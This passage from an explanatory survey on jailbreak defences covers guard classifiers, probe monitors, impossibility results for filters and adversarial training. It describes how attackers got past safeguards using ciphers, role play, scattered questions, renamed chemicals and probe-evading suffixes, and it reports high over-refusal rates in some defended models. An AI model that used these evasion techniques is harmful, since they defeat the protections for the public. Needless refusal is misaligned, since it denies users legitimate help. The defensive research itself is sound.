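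| AdvPrompter | 46% | 93% | 48% | 6% |
| TAP | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 43% | 74% | 20% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 58% | 31% | 26% |

Llama Guard caught the published attack "Adaptive" every time. This attack is in the same optimisation-based family as GCG, and despite its name, Xin and colleagues did not adapt it to these filters. DrAttack was the most successful attack because it split a request into pieces that look less harmful separately.

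CodeChameleon disguises a request as a programming task. Llama Guard detected it more often when checking the answer than when checking the prompt, presumably because the disguise hides the question better than it hides the reply. GradSafe, which checks only prompts, detected none of these attacks on any model.

A low detection rate for answers can mean that few of the answers were harmful. For example, AdvPrompter succeeded on 46% of requests, and Llama Guard flagged 48% of the answers. The last column also includes attempts that got no harmful answer, so it overstates how many attacks would have worked.

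A guard that misses a prompt is evidently more likely to miss the answer too, so checking both helps less than it might seem to. Llama Guard missed 33% of AutoDAN's prompts and 19% of the answers. If these misses were independent, about 6% of attempts would have passed both checks, but 13% did.

o3 was the strongest filter that also let most harmless prompts through. No attack got more than 9% of its attempts past it at both stages. But it took about seven seconds and cost almost one US cent per sample, so it would suit occasional checks better than a busy chat service.

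Xin and colleagues ran one test in which the attacker took the filter into account. TAP uses a language model to keep rewriting a prompt until a judge model classifies the attack as successful. With OpenAI's moderation service in place, the ordinary version succeeded on 28.4% of requests. When TAP had to continue until the answer also passed the moderation filter, its success rate rose to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter did make the attacker work harder, as Xin and colleagues emphasise, but one or two extra rounds is little additional work. TAP also needed no gradient, only the filter's decision on each attempt.

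### Training a guard from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thoroughly tested guard system, which Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in one of these fields. A trick that works on one question is much less dangerous, because someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon.

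They produced the training data in five steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. Have a language model without refusal training write questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
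4. Give a model descriptions of known attacks and have it invent new ones.
5. Add harmless prompts and answers, so that the classifier also learns what to let through.

The developer covers a new danger by adding a rule to the constitution and generating new data. This resembles adding an entry to a blocklist, but each rule produces examples in many languages and styles.

The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and cuts it off as soon as the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues say that this makes GCG and other attacks less effective. To get past the output classifier, an attacker has to make the chatbot write the harmful information in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise, which is harder than getting the chatbot to comply.

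Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with one strategy. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). No submission got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The most successful attacks tended to reword questions to sound harmless, or to produce very long answers that happened to earn points from the automated grader.

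However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that strict could hardly be used in a product, so the result showed only that strong resistance was possible with a very high refusal rate.

A cheaper version, trained on chemical weapons alone, reduced the success rate of a set of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised Claude's refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal rate was low partly because the topic was narrow. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the broader set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

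The company then opened a version to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

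The participants could see right away whether an answer contained enough detail, which a real attacker could not do. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have retrained them after the early successful attacks.

### Reading the question and answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier system was vulnerable to two kinds of attack. In one, the user tells the chatbot to use a harmless phrase, such as "food flavourings", for something else. The answer then looks harmless to the output classifier, which never sees the prompt. In the other, the prompt scatters pieces of a harmful question through a long text and tells the model to put them back together.

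Disguises make the model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that combined scattered questions with disguised answers. A jailbreak that reduces scientific accuracy this much is less useful for making weapons, but the gap between the two attack scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce it less.

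Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt. This was more robust but took 50% more computation to run. To use it less often, they tried a two-stage version in which a smaller classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anybody.

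In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which scores the exchange with a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, but the training labels cover whole conversations. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position t in the text a weight:

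$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s)}$$

Here z̄ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and higher scores mean more suspicion. If the averages at three positions are −3, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. Training therefore concentrates on the passage the probe finds most suspicious. In a harmful conversation, this means mostly ignoring the harmless opening, while in a harmless conversation that passage is the probe's most confident false alarm.

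When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone because they tended to make different mistakes, whereas two separate classifiers made more similar mistakes.

Testers attacked each system by hand. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions:

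| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It refused 0.05% of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its false positive rate on that traffic was at most 0.05%. At that rate, a million harmless prompts would produce at most 500 false alarms, compared with about 88,700 for Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they look only for content about weapons.

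The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence for the last gain in robustness. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the rate of the oldest system in the table, they would have expected to find 3.7. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system. They found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the reward programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

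Attackers can also automate the search without access to the classifiers' internals. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute announced that it had developed an automated attack whose only feedback is whether each input is blocked. It believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Keeping a guard's parameters secret therefore denies attackers the gradient, but they can still use its block decisions to guide the search.

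### Can a probe be fooled?

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other guards because an attacker can control a model's internal activations less easily than what it writes. But *Training Against the Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues, who found suffixes that made a model's activations look harmless to several kinds of monitor while the model still gave harmful answers. An attacker needs access to the activations to optimise against them directly, so this is a more immediate problem for open models than for Claude.

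Probes may also miss unfamiliar attacks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes on 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were highly accurate on methods in the training data but did poorly on methods left out of it. Anthropic's probes are instead trained to detect harmful content, which may vary less between attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data, and it did nearly as well as the larger classifier, though all those exchanges were about the same few kinds of weapon.

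### Guards on newer models

Anthropic still uses classifiers on its more capable models, and the balance between robustness and false alarms has shifted several times. In mid-2026, Amazon reported a way to get past the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the safeguards had blocked out of caution. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the technique nevertheless prompted US export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time.

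That figure describes one known technique, which the new classifier was built to stop, much as Lowd and Meek retrained their spam filters on the attacks that had evaded them. Unlike a new blocklist entry, a classifier can generalise from the new examples to similar attacks, but a success rate on the original technique doesn't show how far it generalises.

False alarms were a larger problem in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than a refusal. Even so, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept blocking work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable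 5's biology safeguards*.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. These classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### What theory says about detection

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that a good enough detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector labels a clean image correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within a distance ε of it. If an attacker alters the image by at most ε/2, a classifier can search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

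The search always finds something, because the clean image is within range. Whatever it finds is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

from the clean image, so its label must be correct. The detector has thus yielded a classifier that resists attacks of half the size.

That classifier may be far too slow to use. The proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of changed tokens, but replacing ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about 10⁴⁵ strings to search. The proof is still a reason to be cautious about claims of robust detection. Anybody who reports a highly robust detector is implicitly claiming a robust classifier too, though possibly a very slow one, and researchers have struggled for years to build robust classifiers.

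*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) considers filters that judge a text by its meaning. If a user can get a model to encrypt its answer, a filter that receives only the encrypted text can't determine what it means. The user can also ask several permitted questions and assemble a forbidden answer from the replies. Similar methods, using ciphers and scattered questions, got past the early Constitutional Classifiers. An exchange classifier covers more of the conversation, but it can't detect how a user combines answers from separate conversations or other sources.

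### A model that no faster filter can protect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist, some specially built models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than they do.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers work on it at once. The best-known kind starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

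$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,\qquad n=p\times q$$

The numbers p and q are primes. As far as anyone knows, someone who has only n must do the squarings one after another. Whoever chose p and q can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

If p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 33, and solving the puzzle directly takes ten squarings. The puzzle's maker knows that (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20 and that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the maker can make the direct method take as long as they like.

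The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt the request. To anyone without the key, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A simple text generator writes an innocent prompt. Such a generator normally makes random choices between possible next words, but here the attacker supplies the bits from step 1 instead. If "please" and "kindly" are equally likely, for example, a 0 could select "please" and a 1 "kindly".
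3. The model reads the prompt and works out which bits would have produced those words.
4. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

Because the hidden bits look random, the finished prompt looks just like the generator's ordinary output. A filter could find the request only by solving the puzzle, and the attacker makes t large enough that the model has time to solve it but the filter doesn't. This works only if the innocent prompts are varied enough to encode the hidden bits.

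Giving the filter more time does not always help. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the attacker can encrypt messages to the model with its public key, the proof extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, a standard definition of practical computation. Both versions require a model that cooperates with attackers. Another result covers filters that read the model's answers, even when they run for longer than the model. It assumes that the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, so it does not apply to something like a recipe for a known poison.

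A chatbot doesn't normally look for hidden bits in its prompts and unlock them by squaring numbers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* concedes that its model is contrived but points out that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. The argument applies most strongly to a company that puts its own filter in front of somebody else's model, because the company can't check what the model does with its input.

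Existing optimised suffixes are also much easier to detect than the prompts in the theorem's proof, which no fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones. A windowed perplexity filter easily catches ordinary GCG suffixes.

The theorem also does not cover filters with access to the model's internals. The constructed model has to decrypt the hidden request before carrying it out, so a defender who could inspect the whole computation could look for the decrypted text. A probe on a real chatbot has a similar advantage over a guard that receives only the prompt, because it can use what the model has computed by the time it answers. The proof does not guarantee that a probe will succeed, and Bailey and colleagues showed that some fail.

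## Can the model be trained to resist?

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model and adjusts its parameters so that the attacks stop working. Several versions have cut GCG's success rate on small open models to 5% or less. But the protection is often weaker against attacks unlike those used in training, and many of the resulting models refuse harmless requests.

### Training on the worst case

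Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a search for parameters that give a low loss even after an attacker has altered every example:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

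Here θ stands for the parameters, x is an input with the correct label y, and δ is a change to the input from a permitted set S. For images, S usually contains every change that moves each pixel by at most ε. The maximum finds the worst permitted change to each example, 𝔼 averages the resulting losses, and the minimum finds the parameters that make this average lowest.

Suppose parameters A give an image a loss of 0.1, but the worst permitted change raises it to 4. Parameters B give the same image a loss of 0.3, and the worst change raises it only to 0.8. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss, so it would select B, whereas ordinary training would select A.

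If the loss on an example stays low enough under the worst permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed on that example. This guarantee requires the developer to find the worst change, but there are far too many possible changes to try them all. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method. After each step, it moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.

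"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how well projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the worst-case perturbation by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The paper therefore conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other attacks that rely only on gradients.

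An adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered handwritten digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under an attack that used a single gradient step. Adversarial training worked less well on small colour photographs, where accuracy was 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training.

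Networks trained on large single-step changes learned to handle those but had no resistance to PGD. The digit classifier's accuracy also dropped sharply once an attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the training limit. Even so, Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers regarded adversarial training as the strongest defence in several domains, but noted that it protects against only a narrow class of attacks.

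### Why text is harder

Attacking training images is fast enough to repeat as the network changes, but finding one optimised string for a chatbot can take hours, and training may require thousands of strings.

There is also no agreed set S for text. For images, a small enough ε keeps the picture looking the same to people, so its correct label stays the same. A developer could train a text model against 20-token suffixes, but an attacker can use a suffix of another length or reword the whole request.

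Finally, chatbots don't have a correct label for every training example, as image classifiers do. An altered picture of a cat should still be labelled "cat", but a refusal is the right answer only to a harmful request. A chatbot trained only on harmful requests and refusals soon refuses everything.

Jain and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of optimisation by using harmful prompts that people had written to provoke bad answers from a chatbot. They trained LLaMA 7B on ordinary instructions, drawing a harmful prompt paired with a refusal 20% of the time. They also tried the same mixture on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had already learned to follow instructions:

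| Training | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmful requests with a suffix answered | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA, with harmful prompts mixed in | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Alpaca, with harmful prompts mixed in | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The suffixes worked almost every time, but the models had hardly learned to refuse plain requests either, and their training contained no optimised strings. The experiment therefore shows that this low-compute substitute failed, but provides little evidence about training on real attacks.

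Jain and colleagues also tried making the harmful answers in the data less likely, as well as making refusals more likely. The model then repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. When they reduced the share of harmful prompts, it repeated a single token.

### Reusing attack strings

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a model on real GCG strings without starting every search from scratch. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats these steps:

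1. Pick eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current version of the model.
3. Update the model so that it is less likely to begin a harmful answer and more likely to refuse, while also training it on ordinary conversations.

Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a fifth of the prompts in its pool to keep the attacks varied. The other prompts carry over, so each of their searches continues from a string that worked on a slightly earlier version of the model.

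The update uses two losses for each attack prompt x:

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\bigl(1-p(\text{agreeing opening}\mid x)\bigr),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x)$$

The "away" loss is 2.3 when the model has a 90% chance of beginning with the agreeing words, and 0.01 when that chance is 1%. The "toward" loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that a full GCG search takes 20 minutes on one GPU. Making eight new strings for each of 500 updates would therefore take

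$$8\times 500\times 20=80{,}000\text{ minutes}$$

or about 1,330 hours. R2D2 finished all its training in 16 hours on eight GPUs, which is 128 GPU-hours.

After R2D2 training, Mistral 7B, an open model, gave in to GCG on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for its 13B version. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, while the ordinary chat version of Mistral 7B scored 6.5.

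The improvement was smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as TAP and a similar rewriting attack called PAIR. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, another chat model built from Mistral 7B. GCG's success rate was 75% on Zephyr and 0% on R2D2, while PAIR's was 87.5% and 60%.

They also found that R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user politely asked whether it could tell one. Most harmful requests in the training data were commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands. It could also answer a dangerous request if the user phrased it as a polite question.

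Standard benchmarks largely missed this problem because they often leave out the chat template's marker tokens. With the template included, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while the original Zephyr refused none.

R2D2 later fell completely to an attack it had not been trained on, according to *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*.

### Perturbing embeddings

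A developer can feed altered embeddings directly into the network, but an attacker can't type them into a chat window. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training a model on them would protect it against strings that people can type.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts the embeddings of a harmful request in ten gradient steps. The shifts make a harmful answer more likely but must stay within a small distance ε of the original embeddings. CAT then updates the model with "toward" and "away" losses similar to R2D2's, along with a loss on ordinary conversations.

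One such attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for five GCG steps in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that their training needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2 overall. The estimate assumes that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. With 500 updates of the same size, the training would still need about 75 times less computation.

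The results before and after CAT were:

| Model | GCG success rate | PAIR success rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

Models trained to resist altered embeddings also resisted GCG well, even though their training included no GCG strings. Similar training without altered embeddings barely helped Gemma, so the alterations seem to have been essential. Protection against PAIR varied much more between models.

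A variant called CAPO compares the likelihoods of the safe and harmful answers with those under the original model, and doesn't need ordinary conversations as training data. It reduced the success rates of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on Phi-3 Mini to zero, but each test used only 40 requests. If an attack's true success rate were 7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of no successes in 40 attempts.

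The effect on harmless requests also varied by model. After CAT, Phi-3 Mini answered 65% of the 40 requests, down from 97.5%, while Gemma and Mistral still answered all of them.

Xhonneux and colleagues checked whether the training had only stalled the attacker's search, as in gradient obfuscation. When they removed the limit on how far an embedding could move, the search succeeded on every model. The gradients were therefore still useful to an attacker, and the training had made the models resistant only to changes within a limited distance.

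### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training alters the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings at its input. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argued in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it. They hoped attacking the deeper layers, which represent more abstract features, would force training to change the processes that produce harmful answers.

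In one experiment, researchers searched for changes to the activations in four layers that would make the model answer each harmful request. They altered only the activations at the request's tokens and limited the size of the changes in each layer. Then they trained the model to refuse with those changes in place. An extra loss term penalised the model for changing its answers to ordinary prompts.

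They compared three versions of Llama 3 8B. One was the original, one had extra refusal training without any attacks, and one also had attacks on its embeddings and hidden layers during training. The tests included prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer:

| Version | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
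| Extra refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with attacks | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

Extra refusal training accounted for most of the fall in GCG's success rate. Including attacks in the training made a clearer difference against PAIR, which had become more successful after refusal training alone. The final model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones.

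On Llama 2 7B, the method used about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 used more than 6,500 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke their Llama 3 model by hand. But their automated judge overcounted successful attacks, and they estimated that in some cases most of the answers it counted were false positives.

### Disrupting harmful representations

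Three of the four researchers who introduced GCG also worked on a defence that needs no attacks during training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that attackers can use endless prompts, but the model must represent harmful content internally to write it. They trained the model so that these representations no longer lead to a useful answer.

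The training uses one collection of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations. It also keeps an unchanged copy of the model. For harmful texts, the developer compares the new model's activations with the copy's and uses the loss

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{a_{\text{new}}\cdot a_{\text{old}}}{\lVert a_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{old}}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction measures how closely the old and new activations point in the same direction. If both are (3, 4), it equals 1. If the old activations are (3, 4) and the new ones are (4, −3), it equals 0, because the two directions are at right angles. The maximum stops training from pushing the activations further apart once they reach right angles.

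For ordinary conversations, another loss penalises any distance between the trained model's activations and the original model's. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts until the two losses count equally. A jailbreak may still get the model to start on harmful content, but its activations should then be rerouted, producing a refusal or incoherent text.

Llama 3 needed an extra step because it already refused most harmful requests. A harmful request would mainly have activated its refusal process, which the developers wanted to keep, so they removed many of the requests from the harmful texts and left only the answers.

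The success rates on two models were as follows, with R2D2 for comparison:

| Attack | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

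R2D2 was slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was trained against, but much worse against PAIR and prefilling. Circuit breakers did little harm to general ability, with MT-Bench scores falling from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3. But refusals of ordinary requests from real chat logs rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

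Attacks on the embeddings succeeded on only 9.6% of requests to the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model. However, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models after a few changes to the attack.

The researchers also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping its answer whenever a probe detected harmful activations. Across five tests on Mistral, attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with the best probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers, though none of the attacks were designed to fool the probe. Much of the benefit may therefore come from monitoring the whole answer, whether or not the defender also changes the activations.

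Circuit breakers can also protect chatbots that accept images. On one such model, they cut the success rate of attacks using PGD-altered images by 84%. But they can't stop an attacker from making an image classifier label a cat as a dog, because neither label is harmful in itself.

### Covering more than one kind of attack

The 2024 methods did best when the test attacks resembled those in training. *MixAT* (2025) combines two kinds of training attack. It first turns a harmful request into a jailbreak using PAP, which rewords requests with persuasion strategies, and then alters the embeddings of the reworded request.

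The researchers also scored defences more strictly, counting a request as broken if at least one attack worked on it. If six attacks each succeed on a different 10% of requests, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries them all will succeed on 60%.

On Zephyr 7B, the results were:

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
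| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings only (CAT) | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection designed to sound dangerous.

Training on paraphrases alone protected the model from PAP but left it vulnerable to GCG, and training on embeddings alone did roughly the reverse. MixAT protected fairly well against both, though GCG remained the most successful attack. MixAT also stopped every PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN attack, though it was not trained on any of them. All three produce readable prompts, as PAP does, so the protection carried over mainly to similar attacks.

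Adding GCG strings to the training closed most of that gap, but it took eight times as much computation and made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. MixAT led to even more of these refusals on Llama 3 8B, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 67.5% to 2.5% but reduced the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 98% to 40%.

Latent adversarial training also did worse in MixAT's tests than in the original study. At least one attack worked on 40% of requests to a published latent-trained version of Llama 3 8B, and that model answered only 63.6% of the harmless prompts. Comparisons across studies need care, though, because results evidently depend heavily on the set-up. PAIR succeeded on R2D2 7.5% of the time in these tests but about 60% of the time in two earlier studies.

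### Missing examples

A model trained on optimised attacks may still fail on a much simpler change. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models refuse a request with an optimised suffix but answer it when a user instead translates it or puts it in the past tense. The paper attributes this to the training data, because adversarial training searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but a few hundred prompts leave out most of the ways people could ask for something harmful.

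Their method, distributional adversarial training, works backwards from harmful answers:

1. Take a harmful answer and have a diffusion language model propose 1,000 prompts that could have led to it. Such a model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, including before the answer.
2. Test the prompts on the target model and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers.
3. Train on these prompts with CAT, altering their embeddings as before.

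This produced 1,600 training prompts. In a comparison, the diffusion model's attack prompts were more varied than GCG's and transferred better to other models, so they are more likely to expose weaknesses that many models share.

Hu and colleagues also proved a bound on the error from using generated prompts instead of real ones:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Each R is the average worst-case loss, M is a limit on the size of the loss, and ε here measures how much the distribution of generated prompts differs from that of real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If M is 10 and ε is 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 1. But nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts, so a developer can't measure ε directly. The bound shows why a better generator should help, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is safe.

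In tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. They compared their method with CAT, latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and the version of MixAT that includes GCG strings. The test attacks included GCG, PAIR and repeated sampling of answers to the plain request. Another test attack used the same diffusion technique as the training, so the models had already been trained against that kind of attack.

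All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The largest commercial models have many other safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of their resistance comes from adversarial training. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated jailbreaks covering 7,826 harmful aims. TAP and PAP together succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Neither attack uses the target's gradient. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that kept adapting to the model's replies.

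## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

An attacker who knows how a defence works can search for inputs that get past it. Researchers playing this role have broken most of the published defences they tried, including many that had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

### Why old attacks make a weak test

Many developers test a defence on a fixed collection of published attacks. This can only give a minimum for what an attacker could achieve, because a real attacker may also try something outside the collection. If s(a) is the share of attempts that succeed with attack a, then

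$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{old attacks}} s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\,\in\,\text{all possible attacks}} s(a)$$

An average over the collection is even less informative, because an attacker can keep using whichever attack works best.

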